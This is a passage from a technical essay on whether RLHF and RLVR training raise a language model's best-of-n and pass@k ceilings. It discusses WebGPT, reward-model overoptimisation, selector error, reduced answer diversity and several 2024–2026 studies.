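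Ideal RLHF therefore doesn't by itself imply a fixed ceiling. The best of 64 answers can improve more than a single answer does, by the same amount, or not at all, depending on how the rewards are distributed. A flat ceiling makes sense if people stop noticing improvements above some level of quality and the starting model already reaches that level in most batches. In Meta's Llama 2 curves, the highest reward score rose as the number of answers grew. That looks more like a bell curve of rewards than a pass mark, though the curves show reward scores rather than human judgements.

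### How badly WebGPT misses the prediction

WebGPT's labellers were imperfect judges. If they and the reward model had ranked answers identically, the labellers would have preferred the supervised model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 98.5% of the time, but they did so only 68% of the time. This affects the prediction because two best-of-64 answers are usually closer in quality than two ordinary ones, and labellers are more likely to disagree about answers of similar quality.

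A rough correction for labeller noise assumes that quality follows a bell curve, that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the reward model always picks the best answer. The 68% result then implies that the supervised model's answers have a standard deviation of about a third of a point. Because noisy labellers hide part of the improvement, a single-answer win rate of 58% now requires an $m$ of about 4, not 1.4. With 64 answers each, the expected win rate falls to about 54%, which would take around 1,200 comparisons to distinguish reliably from a tie.

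If training instead moved the whole bell curve up, as exact RLHF would on rewards of this shape, the gap between the two best answers would stay the same size, and labellers would still prefer the RL model about 58% of the time. The near tie is therefore stronger evidence against this version of ideal RLHF than against the best-of-$m$ version, under which it may be little more than noise.

The KL divergence is a further reason to doubt that the run was close to ideal. Reinforcement learning moved the supervised model by about 12 nats, yet it helped less than choosing the best of 64, which has a divergence of at most 3.17 nats. An ideal run that moved the model by 12 nats should have beaten best-of-64 on the reward model's ranking, so either the run gained less reward than it could have at that divergence, or the labellers did not value what the reward model scored highly.

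Some of the shortfall may come from the web browser rather than the training. Nakano and colleagues point out that with 64 attempts the model can visit many more websites, then use hindsight to judge what it found. The reweighting formula treats the model as able to choose a whole session, but a model that browses once must pick each link before reading the page it leads to, so even perfect training could not fully reproduce the advantage of hindsight in a single attempt.

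### A ceiling measured by a different standard

Exact optimisation can lower the ceiling if the selector judges answers by something other than the quality that training rewards. Gans considers training that combines several criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, into one reward with fixed weights. He proves that if a later user weights the criteria differently and prefers a different answer, a small enough $\beta$ makes the trained model worse for that user than choosing freely from everything the starting model can write.

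Suppose a model can give only two answers, which are equally common before training, and the training reward is 0.1 points higher for the first. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second becomes about 22,000 times rarer than the first. A user who prefers the second answer would almost always find it among 64 samples from the starting model, but only about 0.3% of the time among 64 from the trained model.

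## Why might the best of 64 stay flat in practice?

In WebGPT, choosing the best of 64 answers raised the supervised model's score by 0.75 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, while reinforcement learning raised the score of a single answer by 0.32 points. If the two models' best-of-64 answers tied, choosing among 64 raised the RL model's score by only about 0.43 points, 43% less than it raised the supervised model's.

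Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both optimise against the same reward model, so using one after the other may mostly exploit that model's errors. Reinforcement learning also makes the output less varied, so 64 attempts explore fewer possibilities. It is also possible that the best answers had little room to improve, or that the human comparisons were too few and too coarse to show an improvement. These explanations make different predictions, but more than one may be true.

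### The reward model may pick the wrong answer

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to answers that sound confident. Reinforcement learning makes the language model sound more confident, and best-of-64 then picks the most confident-sounding of 64 answers. The score rises at both steps, but the second step may not improve the answer.

Gao and colleagues measured this kind of error in 2022 with GPT-3 models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. They fitted a separate curve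 for each method, writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimisation. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples and found that its predictions held for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold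 score.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n only reweights answers by rank, whereas each reinforcement learning update changes the model that the last update produced. Some of the change, such as a drift from one phrase to an equally good one, is unrelated to the reward but still adds to the divergence. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. WebGPT's 12 nats therefore don't mean that reinforcement learning optimised the reward model's score nearly four times as hard as best-of-64 did with about 3 nats.

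The proxy score is a better basis for comparison, and at equal proxy scores the two methods reached similar gold scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n, but its gold score peaked higher. Gao and colleagues did not apply best-of-n to a model already trained with reinforcement learning. But if quality depends mainly on how far the proxy score has risen, best-of-64 on the trained model continues along the same curve, and near the peak a large rise in the proxy score brings almost no rise in quality.

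Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall beyond the peak. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, a higher-scoring answer is still better on average, so noise only reduces the benefit of choosing by score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping. Nakano and colleagues raise a related concern about WebGPT, whose reward model learned mostly from answers by supervised models, with and without best-of-n, and so may have been less reliable on the RL model's answers.

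A more direct test is to replace the selector and leave the language model unchanged. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with open models and flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores, for example by taking the lowest of the five. This raised the gold score of best-of-n by up to about 75% over a typical single reward model, which had not selected the better answers already in the batch. However, the batch held 12,500 answers, so the benefit at 64 could be much smaller. Reward models trained on the same labels can also share biases.

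### How selection magnifies small errors

Best-of-n can make any particular answer up to $n$ times more likely. A type of bad answer that appears once in 1,000 ordinary samples could therefore win up to 64 times in 1,000 with best-of-64 if the reward model overrates it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, turn this into a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of some better model. Both are judged by their win rate against single samples from the starting model. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

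$$n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)\;+\;\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how often the reward model and true quality disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. The second term measures how much of the output of the better model $\pi^\star$ consists of answers that the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives too rarely to appear in $n$ samples. Drawing more samples reduces the second term but increases the first.

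The result describes the worst case. With $n=64$ and a reward model that misranks only one pair in 100, the first term is already 2.9, even though a win rate can fall by at most 1. $\varepsilon$ also depends on which model supplies the answers. A reward model that ranks the starting model's answers well may rank the trained model's answers worse, because training has favoured answers that the reward model overrates.

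Sriraman and Block also propose picking at random from a top fraction of the answers instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the fraction is fixed, drawing more samples no longer increases the damage from selector error. Comparing the two methods can also test the reward model's highest scores, which are misleading if people prefer a random pick from the top 16 of 1,024 answers to the top answer itself.

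A selector can agree well with people overall and still choose poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole set, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from recognising that some prompts got better answers than others, which doesn't help choose between answers to one prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices gained only 21.0% of what a perfect selector would have gained over a random pick.

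Some of that loss came from coarse scoring. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of pairs tied. When it compared two answers directly, its share of the possible gain in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%. A trained reward model usually gives finer scores, so it should produce fewer ties. Other judges also did better. GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69% of the possible gain in best-of-4 on a smaller set of prompts.

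A rough calculation shows that, with these correlations, a "best-of-64" result can be far below the best of the 64 answers. If quality and score both follow bell curves for each prompt, a perfect selector's pick is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean quality. A correlation of 0.27 reduces that to 0.63, about what a perfect selector achieves with two or three answers. A correlation of 0.70 reduces it to 1.64, about what a perfect selector achieves with 12. Landesberg did not study RLHF training, so these figures don't show whether training makes selection worse.

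If selector error explains WebGPT's result, the RL model's selected answers should have scored clearly higher on the training reward model than the supervised model's, even though people rated them about the same. With an accurate, independent selector, the RL model's best of 64 should then be better than the supervised model's. GopherCite's drop in plausible ELI5 answers is a hint of such error.

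### The answers may become more alike

The best of 64 answers is better than the average answer because answers vary in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer chosen by a perfect selector has an average quality of $\mu+2.34\sigma$. Training can raise $\mu$ and lower $\sigma$ by amounts that leave this value unchanged.

Suppose the starting model has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training raises the mean to 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.787, a fall of about 21%.

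| Answers drawn | Starting model's expected best | Trained model's expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.05 |

The trained model wins about 65% of comparisons between single answers, but its expected best of 64 is the same as the original model's, and with more than 64 answers its expected best is worse. An experiment that reported only best-of-64 would not show that training had helped at smaller numbers of answers and hurt at larger ones.

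Some evidence that RLHF reduces variety comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, then compared the supervised model with the RLHF model. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured variety in three ways:

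- the number of distinct word sequences, from one to five tokens long, adjusted for length;
- how far apart the summaries were in meaning, according to the sentence-comparison model Sentence-BERT;
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other rather than implying each other, according to a language-inference model.

The RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and in meaning, as measured by Sentence-BERT. The contradiction measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern with OPT, another family of Meta models. The gap between RLHF and supervised training was much smaller when they compared one summary from each of many posts, so most of the lost variety was among answers to the same prompt, which is the variety best-of-n relies on.

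In early tests on instruction following, however, they found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on longer answers, and RLHF also made the answers longer. WebGPT's paragraph-length answers are closer to the answers in those tests than to one-line summaries, so the summary result may not apply to WebGPT.

Variety in text is also different from variety in quality. Sixty-four summaries can use different words and be equally good, and one of two nearly identical answers can be worse because it gets an important date wrong. Kirk and colleagues applied best-of-16 only to the supervised model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the RLHF model's best answers stopped improving. The spread of human ratings among answers to the same prompt would be a better measure here than variety in text.

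Nakano and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the more varied starting model, and did not add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output. A stronger penalty should preserve more of that variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased it, both performance and variety within each prompt fell. Ideal RLHF approaches the starting model as the penalty grows, so this loss of variety probably came from how training worked in practice rather than from the objective itself.

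Less variety also makes selector error more costly. If the reward model's score equals quality plus independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that choosing the best of 64 improves average quality by

$$2.34\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With a perfect selector ($\tau = 0$), the spread of quality would have to shrink by 43% to reduce the benefit of choosing by 43%, as in WebGPT. If the noise was as large as the spread of quality before training, a fall of about 30% in the spread would be enough, because the same noise hides more of the difference between answers when they are closer in quality.

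If reduced variety is the main cause, an accurate selector will not raise the trained model's best of 64 above the original model's. A higher sampling temperature may, because it makes the trained model's answers more varied. But it can also lower their average quality, so researchers would have to test several temperatures.

### There may be little to gain, or too little data to see it

The best of 64 answers may already be as good as people can recognise. On easy prompts, nearly every batch of 64 already contains a success, so training has little room to raise the best-of-64 score. The score can also stay flat on very hard prompts if the model never succeeds, either before or after training. Training changes the score most on prompts between these extremes.

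Gao and colleagues found some evidence that better models gain less from optimisation. Their 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than their 1.2-billion-parameter model, and optimisation raised its score by less. Both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model's smaller gain does not seem to come from faster overoptimisation. They compared only two sizes, and both models improved.

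GopherCite's supervised model still failed on many questions with best-of-64. That doesn't rule out saturation, because success might be almost certain on some questions and almost impossible on the rest. Success rates for individual questions would show whether this was the case.

Human ratings can hide improvements too. WebGPT gave labellers five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", but reduced these to better, worse or equal for training the reward model, and counted a tie as half a win when calculating preference rates. Suppose people would prefer the trained model's best answer 58% of the time, but can see no difference in half the comparisons. If the other half still split 58 to 42, the recorded win rate is 54%. Detecting this smaller lead takes about twice as many comparisons as it would without ties, even though ties reduce random variation.

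A sampling temperature tuned for the supervised model can also put the RL model at a disadvantage, as the Llama 2 results suggest. A fair comparison would tune the temperature separately for each model and number of answers, using prompts kept out of the final test. Separate tuning measures what each model can do at its best temperature, so researchers should also report results at a shared temperature to show the effect of training when the temperature is held fixed.

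If easy prompts explain the result, the trained model should pull ahead on harder prompts, even with the same selector and temperature. If there were too few comparisons, a lead should become clear as researchers collect more ratings, and it could appear at any level of difficulty. WebGPT's near tie fits either explanation.

### Estimating best-of-64 from a larger pool

Drawing one batch of 64 answers per prompt gives a noisy estimate, because the result depends on a single winner. Drawing hundreds of batches would be more precise but would take a lot of compute. Nakano and colleagues describe a method that takes less compute, which is to draw one larger pool and calculate the winners' average score over every possible batch of 64 within it.

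Suppose the pool contains $N$ answers, sorted by the selector from lowest score $S_1$ to highest score $S_N$. Answer $S_i$ wins a batch of $n$ if the batch includes it and takes all its other $n-1$ answers from the $i-1$ ranked below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such batches out of $\binom{N}{n}$ in total. If $Q(S_i)$ is the answer's quality according to a separate judge, the estimate is

$$\widehat{Q}_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,Q(S_i)$$

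A pool of four answers contains six possible pairs for estimating best-of-2. The top answer is the better one in three pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the bottom in none, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The estimate is unbiased because it averages over all the pairs, and each pair is a random sample of two from the model. One pool also gives estimates for every smaller batch size, so researchers can draw the whole best-of-n curve without sampling again.

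The pool needs to be larger than 64 to improve the estimate. With exactly 64 answers, there is only one possible batch, so the top answer has all the weight. With 256, the top answer has 25% of the weight, and the top 16 together have about 99%. People could therefore rate just those 16 and lose very little accuracy.

The formula does not correct the judge's errors. Nakano and colleagues expected even their second reward model to overestimate human preference once $n$ was large enough, because best-of-n would start to exploit that model's errors too. It is safer to have people rate the answers that win most often.

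### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Comparing versions saved during one RLHF run could also separate these explanations. Researchers would draw 256 answers per prompt from each version, at several temperatures, and have both the training reward model and an independent selector rank the same answers. People would then judge the top-ranked answers without knowing which version wrote them or which selector picked them. The independent selector should be trained on different preference data and, ideally, start from a different pretrained model. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models can have substantially correlated errors, so changing only the random seed would not be enough.

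Researchers should sort prompts by difficulty using a separate set of samples from the starting model. If they used the same samples for sorting and testing, some prompts would count as hard only because the starting model happened to do badly on them. New samples would probably do better on those prompts even without training, and researchers would wrongly attribute that improvement to training.

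| Change to the experiment | Selector error | Less varied answers | Prompts too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an accurate independent selector | Trained model pulls ahead | Still flat | Still flat |
| Retune the trained model's temperature | Little change | Trained model may pull ahead | Little change |
| Test on harder prompts | May stay flat | May stay flat | Trained model pulls ahead |
| Draw more than 64 answers | Score rises, but quality may stall or fall | Starting model may overtake | Both stay near the top |

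The saved versions would help show when the problem began. If the selector makes errors, human ratings of the best of 64 might rise early in training and then level off while the reward model's score keeps climbing. If the model loses variety, the spread of human ratings should narrow as the average rises. If the prompts are very easy, the best of 64 should be close to its limit from the start.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used several of these safeguards in a study of image generators. The reinforcement learning used an automatic check of whether an image matched its prompt, rather than human preferences. A separate vision-language model chose the best of 16 images from the starting model, and the study compared that image with a single image from the trained model. When an image had to pass two automatic judges to count as correct, the starting model was 9.3 percentage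 points behind. The gap was 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks by people, and there was no gap when one of the automatic judges was used alone.

The result also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt did not specify an object's position, people found a correct image among three from the starting model about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. When the prompt did specify a position, people found a correct image among eight from the starting model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden most of the difference between the two kinds.

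A version for long written answers would take many hours of human rating. Detecting a small lead like the one expected in WebGPT would take about 1,200 comparisons, or 200 hours at ten minutes each. Testing five saved versions with two selectors would take about 2,000 hours, and splitting the prompts by difficulty or testing more than one temperature would add to that. Researchers could reduce the hours by using the independent selector to find where the results differ most, then concentrating human ratings there. They would still need some ratings on randomly chosen prompts, in case that selector had missed the same improvements as the training reward model.

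## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers show the same pattern?

RLVR is a cleaner test of whether training raises a model's ceiling, because the same checker supplies the reward, selects the best answer and measures the result, so a reward model's errors cannot hide an improvement. A program can also check a sum or run a piece of code in moments, while people would need thousands of hours to rate long written answers. Researchers can therefore draw 1,000 answers to a question and estimate the success rate on each question separately.

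Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no preference data, so its results are only indirect evidence about RLHF. The reward is usually pass or fail, so the best-of-64 score has little room to rise on easy prompts. Many RLVR runs start from the base model rather than a fine-tuned one, and some drop the KL penalty. Pass@k also counts correct answers that a user without a checker might never pick out.

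### Better majority votes, same pass@k

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an early report of the pattern, describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among K samples, but did not raise pass@K.

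Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. A vote over many samples will usually pick the wrong answer, although a batch of 64 almost certainly contains the right one. If training raises the right answer's share to 45%, the vote will usually pick the right answer, but pass@64 can barely rise because it was already near 100%.

*DeepSeekMath* attributes the gain to correct answers moving up among the model's likely outputs, rather than to better fundamental abilities. It suggests that this may be partly because the training questions all came from the data already used for supervised fine-tuning. The experiment falls between RLHF and RLVR, because its reward came from a learned model trained on automatic checks of the final answer instead of human preferences.

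### Up to 1,024 attempts at each problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the pattern much more widely. For mathematics, they compared each of four base models (Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. Most of those runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

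Yue and colleagues tested models on math problems ranging from GSM8K to the 30 hard problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They drew 128 answers per problem on several of the easier sets and 1,024 on AIME. They also tested models that write code and models that solve geometry problems from images. In both areas, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

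With one attempt, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 points on AIME. With more attempts, the starting models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The code and image tests showed a similar pattern.

In one of these crossings, on AIME, the 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a trained coding model solved one new problem but failed on four that its starting model had solved.

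The WebGPT comparison covered only the start and end of training, but Yue and colleagues also tracked one of their own training runs as it progressed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and 500 problems from MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
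|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in single answers came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely moved. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Results from step 150 alone would have suggested that training makes a model more reliable while barely reducing the number of problems it can solve. By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 attempts than before training.

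Yue and colleagues say that starting models consistently solve more problems than trained ones when given many attempts, but their controlled comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms is less clear-cut. At 256 attempts, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the starting model on MATH500, while on Omni-MATH three were ahead and three behind. Most of these gaps are only a handful of problems. The starting model might have overtaken all six with more attempts, but it had not done so by 256.

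The training made correct answers more common, but the trained models still did not reliably give those that the starting model could find in 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH, every algorithm's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

### How the curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them 5% of the time. The trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Their average scores are

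$$\text{start: } 1-0.95^k \qquad\qquad \text{trained: } \tfrac12\left(1-0.1^k\right)$$

| Attempts | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 13 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model is nine times as good on the first attempt. After two or three attempts it has almost certainly solved the first problem, and more attempts cannot help it with the second. The starting model's chance of solving each problem keeps rising with more attempts, and the curves cross at k = 14.

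Raising a problem's single-sample success rate raises its pass@k at every k. If training improved the success rate on every problem, the curves could never cross. A crossing that isn't caused by sampling noise therefore means that training made the model worse at some problems. Training could still have enabled the model to solve new problems, because the curves average gains and losses across problems.

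Ideal RLHF would not produce a crossing either, because it never lowers the highest reward the model can reach. The losses must come from real training, which uses a limited number of samples and one set of weights for all problems.

GRPO's group scoring could be one cause of this. It compares each answer with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, so a problem with a 5% success rate would produce eight failures about 66% of the time. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning from problems it solves more often, and those changes may make it worse at the one it rarely solves.

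### Were the trained model's answers already there?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the curves cross. They argue that the starting model could already produce all the reasoning the trained model uses. To test this, they measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the starting model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

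Here $x$ is the problem, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less probable. For two AIME problems, they drew 16 answers from the starting model and 16 from the trained one. Under the starting model, the trained model's answers had perplexities similar to the lowest among the starting model's own answers, so their tokens had relatively high probabilities on average.

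Two problems are a very small sample, but a more serious weakness is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on one unusual idea, and the starting model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in 10,000. The starting model would almost never produce the idea, yet that token would raise the perplexity of the whole answer by only about 0.9% compared with a token the model was certain of. Long answers can also have low perplexity because they repeat parts of the question. The result suggests that the trained model writes in a style to which the starting model assigns high probability, but it doesn't show that the starting model would find the same solutions.

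Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k, which shows that pass@k at large k can detect a higher ceiling when training produces one.

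The contrast between distillation and RLVR is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The distilled model learned from solutions it might never have written itself, while RLVR could reinforce only solutions the model sampled. But the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had also learned through reinforcement learning, so some of the reasoning that raised the student's ceiling may have come from RLVR on a larger model.

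### Lucky guesses

A checker that tests only the final answer will accept a correct number reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 6% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 64 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. With many attempts, guessing favours the model with the more varied answers, which is usually the starting model.

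Yue and colleagues answered this objection by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model on 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems they could judge, the starting model had sound reasoning on five of six and the trained model on four of six. They also point out that guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test, yet the curves for code crossed too.

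Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale and came to a different conclusion. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an answer only if both the final result and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before it) are correct. If $D$ of $G$ sampled answers meet both conditions, the score for a problem is

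$$\text{CoT-pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{k}}{\binom{G}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the pool include none of the $D$ sound ones. Wen and colleagues applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained one and in places overtook it. When the reasoning was checked, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the starting model's training data ended.

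The judge was a language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and tried three rules: accept the reasoning if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge was too lenient, that probably helped the starting model, which had more lucky answers that could be wrongly accepted. But the judge may have been too strict with the starting model's less orderly style, which would exaggerate the trained model's lead.

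Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 20% of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that average and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. The argument fails if a flawed shortcut gives the right answer more often than sound reasoning does. It is also consistent with sharpening, since training reinforces sound reasoning that the model already samples.

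Both studies can be right about the models they tested. Yue and colleagues read a 7B model's answers to a few very hard problems and showed that some of its rare successes were not luck. Wen and colleagues found that lucky answers from a 32B model were common enough to change the comparison on two exams of 30 problems each. So when k is large and the answers are short numbers, ordinary pass@k is weak evidence that a starting model reasons as well as its trained version.

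### Better reasoning with less variety

A trained model could reason better than the starting model and still have a lower pass@k at large k because it tries fewer approaches. In the two-problem example, suppose each problem needs a different method. The starting model picks one of the two methods at random and carries it out correctly 10% of the time, so it solves each problem in 5% of its attempts. The trained model always picks the first method and carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Its pass@64 is 50%, down from 96%, because it never tries the method that the second problem needs.

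To test whether lost variety explains their result, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are, matched the starting model's. This slightly improved the trained model's performance at large k, but it still did worse than the starting model. They conclude that falling entropy accounts for only part of the shortfall.

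Their test is inconclusive because a higher temperature makes every token choice more random, which may change the wording of a solution without bringing back a method the model has stopped using. A more direct test would be to tell both models to use a particular method and compare how well they carry it out. If the trained model did better with the second method when told to use it, the low pass@64 would reflect its choice of method rather than its ability to reason.

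### The range of difficulty

Some of these benchmarks leave little room for training to increase the number of problems a model can solve. The 7B starting model solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 19 problems. Wen and colleagues found little benefit on MATH500 and AMC23, another competition set, even after checking the reasoning. Their starting model solved those problems correctly without needing many attempts.

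This objection doesn't cover all the results. The starting model failed on about 250 of the Omni-MATH test problems after 256 attempts, and training still lowered the total solved. The starting model also failed on seven AIME problems, and the trained model solved none of them.

But the models in these runs may have had no practical way to learn to solve the unsolved problems, since a model gets no reward on a problem where it never samples a correct answer. Progress is more likely on long tasks like the earlier twenty-step example, but single-answer mathematics problems may include few of these. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with several rounds of feedback could change the result. Wen and colleagues cite a run in which the trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts.

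The choice of training problems also matters. Wen and colleagues found no improvement from RLVR on Minerva, even when they checked the reasoning. Minerva includes many physics questions with free-form answers, but the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

### Facts missed in 128 attempts

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, studied the simpler ability to recall a fact without writing any reasoning first. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Because a correct answer can be worded in several ways, a 72-billion-parameter language model checked the answers. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 92% of 200 answers, and it never accepted an answer that people had rejected.

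On Natural Questions, training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 30% to 46%, with similar gains for the other two models. A trained model often did as well in one or two attempts as its starting model did in 16 or 32. The gap narrowed considerably as the number of attempts approached 256, which suggests that the starting model could already recall most of the facts that training made easier to recall, given enough attempts.

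Yang and colleagues also looked at harder facts, using test questions that the starting model had failed in all of 128 random samples. After training, the model's most likely answer was correct on 6% to 13% of them. By the 95% bound used earlier, a fact missed 128 times could still have had a probability of up to about 2.3%, so these answers need not have been new to the model. The improvement counts as expansion if 128 attempts is the practical limit, but if the limit is 256, some of it would count as sharpening.

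The training questions that helped most were also ones the model had missed 128 times. They made up about 18% of the training data. Training on them alone gave 83% of the improvement from the full set, compared with 70% for an equal number of medium-difficulty questions and 31% for an equal number of easy ones.

This is possible because training samples each question repeatedly. Each question got five attempts in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 in all. If the right answer had a 0.5% chance on each attempt, it would turn up at least once for about 18% of such questions, even if training did not raise that chance along the way. Reinforcing these rare successes then improved recall of other facts. A model can therefore learn from questions it answers wrong in all 128 samples of a test, if the training set contains enough of them.

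But training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The starting models answered only about 4% to 5% of them correctly, and Yang and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare to provide a useful reward.

### A small run on Qwen3-14B

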